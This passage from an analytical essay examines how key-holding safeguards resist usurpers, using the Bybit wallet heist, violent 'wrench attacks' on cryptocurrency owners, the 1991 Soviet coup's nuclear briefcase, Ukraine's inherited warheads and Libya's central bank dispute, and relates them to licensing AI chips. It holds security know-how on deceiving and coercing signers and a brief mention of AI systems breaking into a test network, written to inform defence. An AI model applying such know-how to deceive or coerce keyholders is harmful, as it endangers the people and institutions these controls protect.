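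The thieves did not have to break into Bybit, because its signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by another company, Safe. Safe told Fortune (2025) that the hackers tricked one of its system administrators, took over that person's computer, and added code to the website that would act only when Bybit used it. They worked during the administrator's normal hours to avoid attention, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. The page showed Bybit's staff a legitimate transfer to the right destination, while their signing devices received the thieves' request instead.

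On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. That would have required several separate break-ins, which is roughly what a 3-of-6 rule is meant to ensure. Later findings pointed to the altered website, so a single break-in at a supplier had been enough to mislead every signer.

The thieves recruited none of the six keyholders, which is the count that matters for a usurper. They deceived one administrator at Safe and three signers at Bybit, none of whom had a reason to refuse. Requiring all six signatures would not have helped much, because all six keyholders would have seen the same false page. The wallet accepted the signatures because they were genuine and came from the right people. A blockchain has no equivalent of the browser makers who cut off DigiNotar, so Bybit could not cancel the transfer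 once it had gone through.

### Making signers harder to deceive

Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that Bybit's signers kept their keys in small hardware devices with their own screens, but approved the transaction without checking its full details there. A signing device can generate its display from the request it is about to sign, so a thief who alters a website does not control the device's screen. The thief would have to alter the devices too to deceive a signer who compares the website with the device.

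This works only if people can understand what the device displays. A change to a wallet's program may appear as a long string of digits, and someone who approves such strings every week will stop reading them. Organisations could avoid the problem by setting the device to sign only messages that fit on a small screen in ordinary words, such as a payment of a stated sum to a named account, or a licence for a stated number of chips until a stated date.

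Giving the signers different software would also have helped. If Bybit's six signers had used three unrelated programs, two people on each, any three signers would have included users of at least two programs. If a thief had altered only one program, at least one of those signers would have seen the transfer accurately and could have stopped it and warned the rest. The thief would therefore have had to alter two programs. AI systems broke into the UK institute's test network so cheaply that a second break-in may not cost much more, but it does add another chance of being caught. The benefit disappears if the three programs get their data from the same server.

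A compulsory delay would give people time to notice a mistake that all the signers have made. If the change to Bybit's wallet had been public for a day before it took effect, anyone viewing it in other software could have seen that it was not a routine transfer. A delay only helps if somebody checks the request in that time and can cancel it without the deceived signers' agreement. Delays are impractical for an organisation that signs thousands of requests an hour, but cause little disruption for one that signs a few each month.

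The root zone's rules require IANA to confirm that a key really is Verisign's before signing it, either by tracing it to the previous set of keys or by getting confirmation from Verisign's known representatives through a separate channel. A thief who altered the file on its way to the ceremony would still have to defeat that check.

All these measures help signers see what they are signing, but they do less to protect signers from being given a false reason to sign. An official whose screen correctly shows a licence for 10,000 chips at a hospital research centre still doesn't know whether the centre exists or whether the hospital will use the chips. To find out, somebody has to telephone the hospital or send an inspector, and a delay is useful only if they do so before it ends.

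## Forcing keyholders to cooperate

A readable screen and a phone call to the hospital protect signers who would refuse a request if they knew the truth, but not an official who understands the request and approves it because an armed man is holding their child.

A usurper who coerces keyholders doesn't have to find sympathisers, but coercion creates other work. Recruits answer the telephone, turn up when asked and have reasons to keep quiet, whereas the usurper has to find out who the victims are and where they live, then reach enough of them before the others hear about it. Victims are likely to raise the alarm once they are free, so the usurper must keep the act secret for as long as the forced approval matters. Because frightened people sometimes lie, the usurper also needs someone to check that the code or signature works.

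### Robberies of cryptocurrency owners

The largest body of evidence on coercing keyholders comes from robberies of cryptocurrency owners. Anyone with an owner's private key can move the money, so robbers can demand the key or an immediate transfer. These crimes are called "wrench attacks", after a comic strip about getting past strong encryption by hitting someone with a $5 wrench until he reveals the password.

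In *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024) made the first comprehensive study of physical attacks on cryptocurrency owners. They took a list of press reports kept by the cryptocurrency specialist Jameson Lopp, added a few cases from an online forum, and dropped those that did not fit their definition. The remaining 105 attacks, from 2014 to October 2023, were mostly burglaries (38), kidnappings (24) and robberies (23). The attackers got the money or the means of reaching it in 70 cases and failed in 29, and the outcome of the other six is unknown. Many of the failures came from the problem of checking: the wallet was empty, or the victim handed over a false key. Other attacks failed because the victim refused.

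Press reports miss many attacks. Ordekian and colleagues also interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 attacks. The victims had reported only two of these to the police. Some feared that a report would expose them as people worth robbing again.

More recent counts are higher but disagree. The security company CertiK counted 72 attacks worldwide in 2025, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). CertiK's *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) lists 52 for the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. CertiK includes only public cases that it can verify. It counted 33 of the 52 in France, while the French interior minister gave a figure of 77 for France in the same period. Coinlive (2026) reports that French prosecutors recorded 18 cases in 2024 and 67 in 2025.

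For a usurper, the share of attacks that succeed matters more than the number of attacks. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that 67% of attempts led to a payment in 2024, 49% in 2025 and 26% in 2026 up to late June, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). Chainalysis attributes the fall to a wave of less selective attacks in France, which displaced the carefully researched ones of earlier years. Reporting may also explain some of the fall, because newspapers following a crime wave will cover failed attempts they would once have ignored. A usurper who prepared well might do better than 26%, but even the 2024 figure implies that about a third of attempts against a single victim fail.

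### The kidnapping of David Balland

Ledger is a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. In the early hours of 21 January 2025, a gang took one of its co-founders, David Balland, and his partner from their home in central France. The kidnappers separated the couple at once and then contacted another Ledger co-founder, according to Sifted's *Ledger founder David Balland released after kidnapping in France* (2025). They wanted a ransom in cryptocurrency, which the newspaper Le Parisien put at €10 million. To speed up the payment, they cut off one of Balland's fingers and sent a video of it to the co-founder, Éric Larchevêque, according to ForkLog, citing Le Parisien.

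Investigators let Larchevêque pay part of the ransom, which kept the negotiations going and helped them locate the kidnappers. According to COIN360, more than 230 gendarmes took part in the response, along with specialists who traced the money. On Wednesday night the GIGN, an elite gendarmerie unit that handles hostage situations, freed Balland in the town of Châteauroux. On Thursday the unit found his partner tied up in a vehicle, as NPR's *Kidnappers in France target cryptocurrency entrepreneurs for ransom* (2025) reports.

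The gang gained very little from the kidnapping. The Paris prosecutor said the authorities had traced and frozen almost all of the money paid (Bloomberg Law, *French Crypto Startup Co-Founder Freed After Kidnapping*, 2025). Balland later shared a screenshot showing 27 failed attempts to withdraw funds from his captors' wallet. Police had ten people in custody within days (Hogg, *French military police rescue co-founder of €1.3bn crypto startup Ledger*, 2025). About a year later, they arrested another suspect, who had fled to Spain, and said they had now caught everyone who carried out the attack (DL News, *Police arrest suspect in Ledger founder kidnapping case*).

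The kidnappers found their victim and reached him easily, but they could not keep the crime secret because their plan depended on telling Larchevêque. Anyone who pressures a keyholder through a hostage has the same problem, because the keyholder must remain free in order to act and can therefore call the police.

Attackers increasingly use hostages this way. A few months after the Balland case, kidnappers seized the father of a man who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency, cut off one of the father's fingers and sent the son a video. Police freed the father after two days and arrested seven people, Fortune (2025) reported. By early 2026, according to Chainalysis, relatives or acquaintances were the targets in 25–30% of attacks worldwide and more than 40% of those in France. An official whose smart card never leaves a guarded building is just as exposed, because the official's family lives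 outside it.

### Duress codes and enforced delays

A duress code is a second PIN that a keyholder enters under threat. The device appears to accept it but secretly does something else, such as sending an alarm or opening a decoy account. CertiK recommends that families agree on emergency code words on the same principle, though it gives no figures on how often they have worked.

What a duress code should do depends on whether the attacker can test the result. A chip licence is easy to test, because the chip either runs or it doesn't. A duress code that produced a false licence would therefore put the official in danger within minutes. A safer code would produce a real licence and silently alert somebody, who could then refuse to renew it. The attacker could still use the chips until the licence ran out.

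An alarm is useless unless somebody outside the attacker's control responds to it. If it goes to a duty officer who works for the usurper, the keyholder has taken a risk for nothing. An attacker who knows that duress codes exist can also hold a keyholder's relative hostage until the licence has worked for a week, and few parents would risk raising the alarm if the hostage were their child.

An enforced delay can protect victims without requiring them to resist their attackers. In two of the cases that Ordekian and colleagues studied, the attackers forced a transfer through an exchange, a company that trades and holds cryptocurrency for its customers. The exchanges delayed the transfers for 24 hours, and the victims used that time to have them stopped.

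Attackers can respond by holding the victim until the delay ends, but this makes the crime much harder. In April 2026 intruders in north-west France tied up a mother, her two children and two grandparents for several hours and forced a transfer of about $820,000. With a one-day delay, they would have had to guard five people overnight while employers, schools and neighbours began to wonder where they were. Chainalysis points out that kidnapping takes more planning than a home invasion and exposes the attackers for longer (Muncaster, 2026, *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses*).

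Some gangs do hold their victims for days or weeks. Kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days in April 2026, until his family paid about $3 million in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The authorities later recovered more than four fifths of it. In New York, an Italian man said captors had tortured him for weeks in a Manhattan townhouse to get his bitcoin, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A 24-hour delay would therefore stop many robbers but not a determined kidnapper. A two-week delay would be a bigger obstacle, but if the attacker still has the keyholder when it ends, somebody else must cancel the request.

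### Holders who are hard to find, far apart or unable to act alone

Secrecy hinders the attacker's first task, which is to identify the keyholders. The security researcher Olejnik notes that the French interior ministry advises cryptocurrency owners not to hint publicly at what they hold. But a list of keyholders must still exist somewhere, because somebody appoints them, pays them and issues their cards. That list could leak. Authorities allege that in 2024 a French tax official stole and sold files on wealthy cryptocurrency owners, with their names, addresses and holdings. In January 2026 the case became public and a tax-reporting company disclosed a separate leak affecting some 50,000 users. Attacks in France rose from about 1.9 a month in 2025 to 4.6 a month in the first half of 2026, and Chainalysis considers the leaked data the most likely cause.

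Keeping the keyholders secret has another drawback when the lock is meant to stop usurpers, because the public can't tell whether the five officials are independent of one another or all old friends of the president.

Distance makes it harder to reach several holders at once. An attacker who needs three people in three cities can send three teams on the same night, or use one team and hope nobody misses the first victim before it reaches the third. If the cities are in different countries, the attacker also has to deal with different police forces. This protection is lost whenever the holders travel to the same place, as the root key's crypto officers do for a ceremony. Holders who can sign from where they live avoid this, but they have to keep a signing device within reach.

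With a quorum, no single victim can give the attacker what they want, either. Ordekian and colleagues recommend wallets that need several signatures partly for this reason, since a victim can then plausibly say they can't transfer the money. Gangs that know this may choose somebody else, but a gang that doesn't know or believe it may go on hurting a victim who can't comply.

Balland's kidnappers got their payment from a colleague who wanted to save him. Similarly, an attacker holding one of five keyholders could send a video to the other four and demand two more signatures. The other four would be free to call the police, but they might also sign. An organisation can reduce this risk with a rule, known to everyone, that nobody signs anything while a keyholder is missing. The rule would be hard to follow, and an attacker who only wanted to stop all signing could do so by kidnapping one keyholder.

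### Whether force is as cheap as theft

*The Rise of Crypto Wrench Attacks*, by the British trade association CryptoUK, calls physical intimidation "low-cost and immediate" compared with hacking. This is largely true for a single owner at home, because an owner who keeps the key personally can often move everything at once without asking anyone. CertiK describes an attack in Britain in which one victim surrendered about $24 million, a large haul even for skilled hackers.

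But using force requires people, usually several. Counting each victim separately, Ordekian and colleagues attributed 100 attacks to groups and only 15 to lone offenders. French police made about 200 arrests over such attacks in the first half of 2026. By contrast, the AI models in the UK institute's test broke in cheaply and without human help. If a key is already active on a connected server, as DigiNotar's were, breaking in remotely to use it is likely to be cheaper and safer than threatening anybody. Force becomes attractive when the card is in a vault and only its holder can get it out.

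The people who use force are also easy to replace. CertiK describes organisers who never go near the victim and who, directly or through local coordinators, hire young men on messaging apps for a fixed fee. DL News (2026) reports that a confidential French police memo attributes many of the country's kidnappings to crime bosses abroad. The hired men, like hired burglars, need not know what the job is for.

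A usurper also has more to lose from a failed attempt than a gang does. A gang that fails against one owner can try another, but a failed attack on a licensing official would alert the whole regulator and perhaps reveal the plot. The reward is also shorter-lived. A gang can keep stolen money unless somebody freezes it, but a licence expires, so the usurper would have to keep the officials captive or force them again at every renewal.

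Bodyguards could make an attack harder, but they are expensive. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase spent $6.2 million on its chief executive's personal security in 2025, according to DSHR's Blog. Few regulators could spend that much on each of five officials, let alone on their parents and children.

### When the attacker commands the police

The state rescued Balland and the father in Paris, and it saved the family in Malaysia most of their money. If the usurper is a head of government or an interior minister, the gendarmes who would otherwise search for a missing keyholder may be holding that person captive.

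Five of the cases that Ordekian and colleagues collected show this on a small scale. Corrupt officers in India, Ukraine and Nigeria took cryptocurrency owners to police stations and extorted money from them with false reports and accusations. The officers did not need to hide their victims, because police stations ordinarily hold detained people. In March 2026, robbers near Paris, who lacked the authority of real officers, posed as police to force a couple to hand over about $1 million in bitcoin.

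A usurper who commands the police can find keyholders in personnel files and arrest them all on the same morning. An arrest attracts less suspicion than an open abduction, such as the one at Libya's central bank in 2024, and a court order may make force unnecessary. The usurper can also hold the keyholders until the licences have worked. Even measures meant to protect keyholders may help the usurper. France has promised people at risk priority access to the emergency services and security checks of their homes, according to COIN360, and the officers who carry out those checks learn how to enter the homes.

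The defences then depend on people whom the usurper cannot arrest. A duress alarm could go to a regulator in another country, or to a chip manufacturer that can withhold the next licence. A delay would help if those outsiders could cancel the request, especially if the usurper needed the chips during the coup rather than months later. Keyholders who live abroad are out of reach of the local police, but their relatives may not be. A government choosing foreign keyholders would therefore have to consider where their families live.

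## Nuclear codes during the Soviet collapse

During an attempt to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, senior Soviet army and KGB officers cut him off from the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. The plotters had the tokens, but could not be sure that the people who controlled the weapons would obey them. Four months later the Soviet Union broke up, leaving newly independent Ukraine with about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads. Ukraine paid the people who looked after these weapons, but the codes stayed in Moscow.

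### How the Soviet locks worked

Many nuclear weapons have a coded lock, which American engineers call a permissive action link, and will not work until someone enters the right code. *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R* (Blair, 1992) describes locks inside the warhead, which prevent it from detonating, and locks on the bomber or missile, which stop the bomb racks from opening or the missile from starting its final countdown. A lock on the bomber or missile gives less protection, because someone who removes the warhead leaves the lock behind. Blair, a former US missile launch officer who had interviewed Soviet rocket officers, thought many Soviet cruise missiles and most short-range weapons had this weakness.

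In the Soviet Union, the General Staff, the central command body of the armed forces, held the nuclear unlock codes. To order a strike, the president would direct the defence minister, who would direct the General Staff, which would send the codes to the units in the field.

The procedure therefore required both permission from the top and the release of codes that made the weapons usable. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* calls these "authorizing" and "enabling" controls and compares them to legal ownership and physical possession.

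The briefcase, code-named Cheget, belonged to the first part. It contained a terminal that the president could use to send a coded authorisation to the General Staff. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff had briefcases too.

According to Blair, no single person could send all the codes needed for a launch. Except in extreme wartime conditions, the president, the defence minister, the chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the nuclear forces all had to agree and take part, so any one of them could block a launch. The designers made the checks stricter at higher ranks because a rogue leadership might fire thousands of weapons, rather than the one that a rogue field commander might fire.

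### The briefcase at Foros

When the coup began, Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea, with nine officers who looked after the briefcase and its communications. Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov, who prosecuted the plotters, later published an account of what happened to the officers. Mikhail Tsypkin of the US Naval Postgraduate School translated much of it in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (2004).

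Three officers at a time kept watch in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from the president's house. The rest lived at a nearby military resort, where they had no radio or television and had to ask the manager for a telephone.

At 16:32 on 18 August the officers on watch lost every line except a radio telephone to a local government exchange. Staff at the exchange told them there had been a breakdown. A few minutes later General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the Soviet ground forces and one of the plotters, sent for the senior officer, Vladimir Kirillov. Varennikov told him that the equipment was supposed to be off and would stay off for 24 hours. Kirillov kept trying to reach Moscow, but after 17:00 the exchange stopped answering. When he asked the KGB general in charge of the leaders' bodyguards what was happening, the general told him it was none of his business.

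The KGB could do all this easily because it ran the government's telephones and guarded the residence gates. The next morning its guards turned away the relief shift. One of the guards' officers gave the shift's commander a transistor radio, and he learned about the coup from it.

In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division that operated the briefcase, heard about the fault soon after 17:00 on the first day. The following morning his duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable, but by then Boldyrev had heard about the coup on the radio and drew his own conclusions about the cause. At 8:30 his superior ordered him to bring the briefcase and its officers back to Moscow. The officers on watch left the residence with their equipment by 14:00, and that evening the whole group flew to Moscow in the president's plane. By then somebody had erased the terminal's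 memory, which made the terminal useless.

As far as the prosecutors' account shows, none of the nine officers joined the plot. Their communication lines went dead, they received an order through their normal chain of command, and they handed the briefcase to representatives of the General Staff at the airport. Tsypkin thinks decades of fear of the KGB help explain why the officers and their superiors tolerated its interference. The plotters thus needed only people who already worked for them and some confused officers who followed orders to deprive Gorbachev of his token, though the terminal they got was empty.

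### Whether a launch needed the briefcase

The prosecutors' witnesses disagreed about how the loss of the briefcase affected nuclear command. Boldyrev testified that the whole command system stopped working if the president's terminal was disconnected. By his account, the plotters had disabled the system by cutting a few telephone lines. But Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission that supervised the Soviet defence industry, said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president's authorisation.

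The Moscow Times sides with Maslyukov, calling the briefcase "nonessential". Its article draws on interviews with army officers that Stepankov published in a Russian newspaper. It also reports that Boldyrev went home as usual on the first evening, which suggests he did not believe his country had just lost its nuclear deterrent.

Boldyrev may have been describing the normal procedure and Maslyukov an emergency one. Blair's account is consistent with both, since in it everyone had to agree except in extreme wartime conditions. Maslyukov's version is also more plausible as a design, because the Soviet leadership planned for a surprise attack. If the system had failed whenever the president's line went dead, an enemy could have disabled it by attacking that line first.

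Outside experts that week worried instead that the plotters could launch nuclear weapons. Roald Sagdeyev, formerly a leading figure in the Soviet space programme, said that the chief of the General Staff could fire strategic weapons by combining the president's codes with the defence minister's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991). The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, was one of the plotters, and Sagdeyev thought they probably had Gorbachev's codes too.

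Later evidence suggests that holding the briefcases would not have been enough. Tsypkin reports that operators in Moscow deactivated the other two briefcases after Gorbachev's disappeared from the network. General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, told an Italian newspaper soon after the coup that he had changed the codes, making all three briefcases useless. He had a motive to say this, since people were asking which side he had been on. Tsypkin counts him among the coup's supporters, but Gorbachev said he was not one and made him defence minister as soon as it failed. In both accounts of how the briefcases were disabled, people in Moscow's military command could switch one off, including the defence minister's, without its holder's consent.

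The General Staff could also decline to activate a briefcase. Under the Soviet rules of succession, it should have activated a spare for the vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, once Gorbachev was out of office. Yanaev, the plotters' figurehead, claimed the presidency, but there is no evidence that he ever received a briefcase. Tsypkin's explanation is that the generals doubted the coup would last and did not want to answer to Gorbachev or the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, if it failed. Yanaev was also drunk throughout, and his hands shook at his press conference.

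### What the commanders would have done

The defence minister, and perhaps the chief of the General Staff, supported the plotters. The commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force, the three services with strategic nuclear weapons, do not seem to have done so. Tsypkin says that all three doubted the coup would succeed, and that well-informed sources suggest they agreed to block any orders from the plotters to the nuclear forces. *The Power of the NPT* (Budjeryn, 2016), a history of nuclear disarmament in the former Soviet republics, mentions a report that the rocket forces' commander, Yuri Maksimov, lowered the alert level of the land-based missiles.

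This evidence is weaker than it looks. For the commanders' doubts, Tsypkin relies on the memoirs of the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who became defence minister after the coup and had good reason to stress his distance from it. More importantly, the commanders might well have refused an order to launch, but there is no record of anyone giving them one. The plotters wanted to govern the Soviet Union, and firing missiles at another country would not have helped them do that.

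The president's briefcase would have been worthless by itself to a thief, because the General Staff still had to accept its messages and release the codes. A usurper therefore had to win over, deceive or coerce several senior officers who each commanded thousands of people. A usurper who controlled the General Staff and the nuclear commanders might not have needed the briefcase at all.

That is a real obstacle, but its strength depends on how many of those officers are already in the plot. Blair concedes that no safeguard works reliably against widespread collusion at the very top. Automation makes the problem worse. During the coup, Blair told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet leadership could fire some of its newer missiles by remote command, bypassing everyone in between.

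### The weapons that Ukraine inherited

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine had the third-largest arsenal in the world. Its 130 SS-19 missiles carried six warheads each and its 46 SS-24 missiles carried ten each, for a total of 1,240 warheads. Counts of the weapons for its 44 long-range bombers vary. Budjeryn gives 588 cruise missiles, while *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) gives 1,068. *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair, 1993) estimates roughly 670 bomber warheads, which fits the usual overall total of about 1,900.

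Ukraine also had more than 2,600 short-range weapons, but these were back in Russia by May 1992. The argument over the next two years was about the strategic weapons.

Only Yeltsin and Shaposhnikov, by then the commander of the former Soviet republics' joint forces, could order a nuclear launch. Yeltsin made a political promise to get the agreement of the Ukrainian, Belarusian and Kazakh leaders first, but the equipment would have worked without their consent. A special telephone line connected the four leaders. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, Yeltsin also allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip the consultation in an emergency.

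### What possession gave Ukraine

In April 1992 the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, declared "administrative control" over the strategic forces in his country. Ukraine paid and housed the troops and asked them to swear loyalty. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that all the soldiers in the missile units had taken the oath, but not all the officers. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25* reports that by mid-1993 many of the units with physical custody of the warheads had also taken it.

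Ukraine's environment minister, Yuriy Kostenko, told the Los Angeles Times, "No one fully controls the weapons in Ukraine today." Russia could launch the missiles, he said, but could not take them away without military force. This gave Ukraine a strong bargaining position, and it eventually exchanged the warheads for security assurances, help dismantling the missiles, and fuel for its nuclear power stations.

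Having the missiles on its soil also gave Ukraine some ability to obstruct a launch, though it could not reliably prevent one. Orders from Moscow to the missile fields normally passed through an army headquarters at Vinnitsa, and by 1992 Kravchuk could apparently cut the connection there. Blair calls this a "primitive physical veto", and adds that Moscow could bypass Vinnitsa in an emergency. Ukraine wanted a "blocking button" built into the command system, but in April 1992 Yakiv Aizenberg, who ran the Kharkiv company that designed missile guidance systems, told the government that this was impossible without Russia's agreement.

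It was further from being able to fire them itself. The unlock codes were in Moscow, and the missiles' computers held targets that Soviet planners had chosen. Soviet engineers had also added systems that resisted attempts to bypass the locks and raised an alarm. Moscow could probably have responded by disabling the launchers remotely, since Blair lists electronic systems for doing this among the main Soviet safeguards.

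The bomber weapons looked easier, because Ukraine may already have had effective custody of them, but Blair reports a belief that their locks were still intact and that Russia had removed guidance parts from the cruise missiles. In an interview with Giacomo (2022), *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, Budjeryn says that the missiles were poorly suited to threatening neighbouring Russia because they were built to fly 10,000 kilometres or more. Blair, by contrast, thought that Ukraine could have aimed them at Moscow once it had entered new targets.

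Even if Ukraine had unlocked the weapons, they would not have lasted indefinitely, and it would have had to maintain them. It had no factory for making warheads, no plant for enriching uranium and no test site, and it relied on Russia to service the warheads it had. Soviet missiles had a guaranteed life of about seven to ten years, and the SS-19s had been in Ukraine since the early 1980s.

### How long the locks would have held

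Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control range from a few months to a year and a half. They measure different things, and none is based on a known successful attempt.

The figure of six months to a year comes from Time, which attributed it to senior Russian military officers. The officers said Ukraine was "going all out" to break the codes, especially those for the cruise missiles and bombs carried by its aircraft. Time did not name the officers or explain how they reached the figure. They may have known the locks well, since their own side had built them. But Russia was then pressing other countries to make Ukraine disarm, and a short estimate made the matter look urgent, so the figure is best treated as a claim by one side in a dispute.

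In 1993, Blair estimated that Ukraine would need "several months" to seize the missiles intact, get around the locks and program new targets. He expected the locks to take less time than the targeting, which he considered the only major obstacle once the locks were bypassed. But the estimate holds only if Ukraine could work undisturbed, which in practice meant that Russia would have to let it. Blair knew a great deal about Soviet nuclear command, although he was judging the locks from outside.

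Budjeryn's 2016 article *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?* gives the longest estimate, 12 to 18 months for full operational control. This covers more than breaking the codes, because full operational control also means being able to choose targets, send orders to forces and trust that they will work. Budjeryn was writing more than twenty years after the Soviet collapse, and she had access to Ukrainian archives but no trial of the locks to go on. In a 2022 interview with Giacomo, she said more loosely that Ukraine could have established control "with some effort".

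These figures are too uncertain to distinguish between, say, eight months and fourteen. But sources with quite different interests all thought of the locks as a delay, and none expected them to hold for decades. Blair says that designers build such devices to resist tampering for a limited time, and that someone can eventually bypass almost any of them. Someone holding a locked warhead or AI chip doesn't have to guess the code, because with time and a workshop they may be able to get around the part that checks it.

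### The people Ukraine would have needed

Ukraine could consider this only because it had inherited much of the Soviet missile industry. War on the Rocks argues that the industry's expertise gave Ukraine a bigger opportunity than the weapons, whose keys were in Moscow.

Kravchuk's government knew who the experts were, because it invited them to a meeting of its Defence Council on 2 April 1992. Aizenberg's company, Khartron, designed guidance and control systems, so its engineers would have been the obvious people to reprogram the targets and study the locks. Stanislav Konyukhov, chief designer at Pivdenne, which designed the SS-24 missile, also attended, as did the directors of nuclear research institutes in Kharkiv and Kyiv. The institutes' staff did not design warheads, and the warhead designers worked in Russia. Ukraine would also have needed the missile crews and the units that guarded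 the warheads, including officers who had not sworn loyalty to Ukraine.

The sources do not give the number of people the work would have taken, but it would certainly have been more than a handful, and any of them could have refused or warned somebody. Getting past the lock would have required the cooperation of a larger number of engineers and soldiers in Ukraine instead of a few keyholders in Moscow. This was an advantage for the Ukrainian government, which already paid most of these engineers and soldiers and could appeal to their patriotism. A small group of plotters who had captured a missile base would have found it much harder to get past the lock. The estimates above do not apply to such a group because they are for a country of 52 million people with one of the world's largest missile factories.

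The experts at the meeting spent most of their time on how to dismantle the weapons safely, and they thought the 1994 deadline was unrealistic. Konyukhov wanted to keep the SS-24s for a while and suggested a trade in which Ukrainian engineers would keep maintaining some of Russia's heaviest missiles if Russia serviced the warheads in Ukraine. But even he proposed eventually replacing the SS-24s with precise conventional weapons.

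Sinovets and Budjeryn found little sign that Ukraine's leaders seriously considered keeping a nuclear deterrent. Kravchuk was committed to disarmament, and the government claimed ownership of the weapons mainly to secure compensation and equal standing with Russia. The Belfer Center mentions reports that Ukraine was trying to gain access to the control systems, so some people may have wanted to keep the option open. But Ukraine made no determined national effort to break the locks, so their survival is weak evidence of their strength.

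The locks gave other governments time to act. The United States made clear that Ukraine would lose economic aid and military cooperation if it took control of the weapons. Russia might have attacked in response. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed on terms for giving up the warheads, and the last of them left for Russia in 1996. If Ukraine had been determined to use the weapons and Russia had done nothing, the codes would probably have delayed it by some months.

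## Taking control of the institution that issues the keys

The officers in Moscow could withhold the missile codes from Ukraine indefinitely because Ukraine had no power to dismiss them. Most keyholders are in a less secure position, because the authority that issued their cards can cancel those cards and issue new ones to somebody else. A person who controls the authority may therefore be able to wait for new keyholders instead of overcoming a refusal.

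If three officials refuse to sign under a 3-of-5 rule, the authority needs only one new signer to join the two who are willing. It doesn't have to dismiss anybody, since it can enrol a sixth keyholder and still require three signatures. If all five refuse, it needs three new signers. In general, when a rule requires k signatures and w of the existing keyholders are willing, the authority has to appoint k − w more. Raising k increases the number of appointments needed, but it doesn't stop someone who has the power to appoint keyholders.

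The new signers are technically recruits, but they are not much of an obstacle because the usurper can choose them from his existing supporters.

The administrators who enrol the new cards could refuse too, if they knew what was going on. But the job looks the same as replacing a retired colleague, so they may have no reason to ask questions.

A refusal therefore delays the takeover. The value of the delay depends on how long the replacement takes and what other people do in the meantime. In 2024, for example, the governor of Libya's central bank refused to step down and left his successors without the passwords.

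### The struggle for the Central Bank of Libya

The bank receives Libya's oil revenue and pays public salaries across a country with two rival governments. Prime Minister Abdulhamid Dbeibah leads the UN-recognised government in Tripoli. The other, in the east, depends on the military commander Khalifa Haftar. Sadiq al-Kabir, who had been the bank's governor since 2011, had fallen out with Dbeibah over spending and seemed to be moving closer to Haftar, according to Reuters' *Libya central bank showdown risks spiralling into wider crisis* (2024).

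Kabir had already survived one attempt to replace him. In 2014 the eastern parliament, which then had international recognition, appointed his deputy as governor. Kabir kept control of the bank's SWIFT codes, which banks use to identify one another, and Western governments continued to treat him as governor. New Lines Magazine's *How Libya's Central Bank Chief Survived a Decade of Conflict* attributes his victory to their recognition of him. His rival could create money for use inside Libya, and had billions of dinars printed in Russia, but had no access to dollars.

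The 2024 crisis began on 11 August, when armed men besieged the bank to make Kabir resign, according to Libyan media reports cited in AFP's *US backs UN bid to resolve dispute over Libya central bank* (2024). A week later an unidentified group took the bank's head of information technology, Musab Msallem, from his home. DW's *Libya central bank halts operations over employee abduction* (2024) reports that the bank refused to work until he was free and said other executives had been threatened with abduction. The kidnappers released him the same day.

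Winer (2024), a former US special envoy to Libya, writes in *Brokering a solution to the Libyan Central Bank crisis* that Msallem had the passwords for the payment systems. The kidnappers may have wanted those passwords, but Richard Norland, the American envoy at the time, thought they were trying to force Kabir out. If the kidnappers did get any passwords, the new management does not seem to have benefited, because it was still asking for them nine days later.

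On the day of the abduction, the Presidential Council, the body in Tripoli that acts as head of state, announced it was replacing Kabir. It relied on a 2018 vote in which the eastern parliament had chosen Mohamed al-Shukri as governor. But the parliament and the High Council of State, an advisory chamber in Tripoli, both rejected the move, according to a United Nations report (2024). On 22 August Shukri declined the job because the two chambers had not agreed on it.

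The armed group guarding the bank's headquarters probably mattered more than the decree. The group, called the Deterrence Apparatus, had protected the building since 2020 and had its own reasons to keep Kabir in office. By August 2024 the other armed groups in Tripoli had isolated it. Its leader allowed Kabir's removal in order to make peace with them, according to Plamenac, Kerschischnig and colleagues (2024), in *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973*. Their account of the armed groups comes mostly from confidential sources, so outsiders can't check it. If it is right, one commander's decision removed most of the bank's physical protection.

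On the morning of 25 August, the council's handover committee found the doors closed, the employees gone and important operations shut down. The committee forced its way in without fighting, and by the end of the day a new board was in the building, as Libya Security Monitor's *PC-appointed board takes over CBL HQ amid condemnations* (2024) reports. The eastern authorities responded by halting oil production.

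The new board could not make payments. Two days after the entry, its head, Abdel Fattah Ghaffar, appealed to Kabir on television to "give the people the passwords", according to Bloomberg's *Libya's Central Bank Coup Turns to Farce With Plea for Passwords* (2024). The board advised commercial banks to pay state salaries from their own reserves and promised to repay them later. Kabir told the same banks to ignore people "impersonating" board members. He still controlled the central bank's website and published his instruction there, while the board issued its statements on the bank's verified Facebook page. Commercial banks had to decide which of them represented the central bank.

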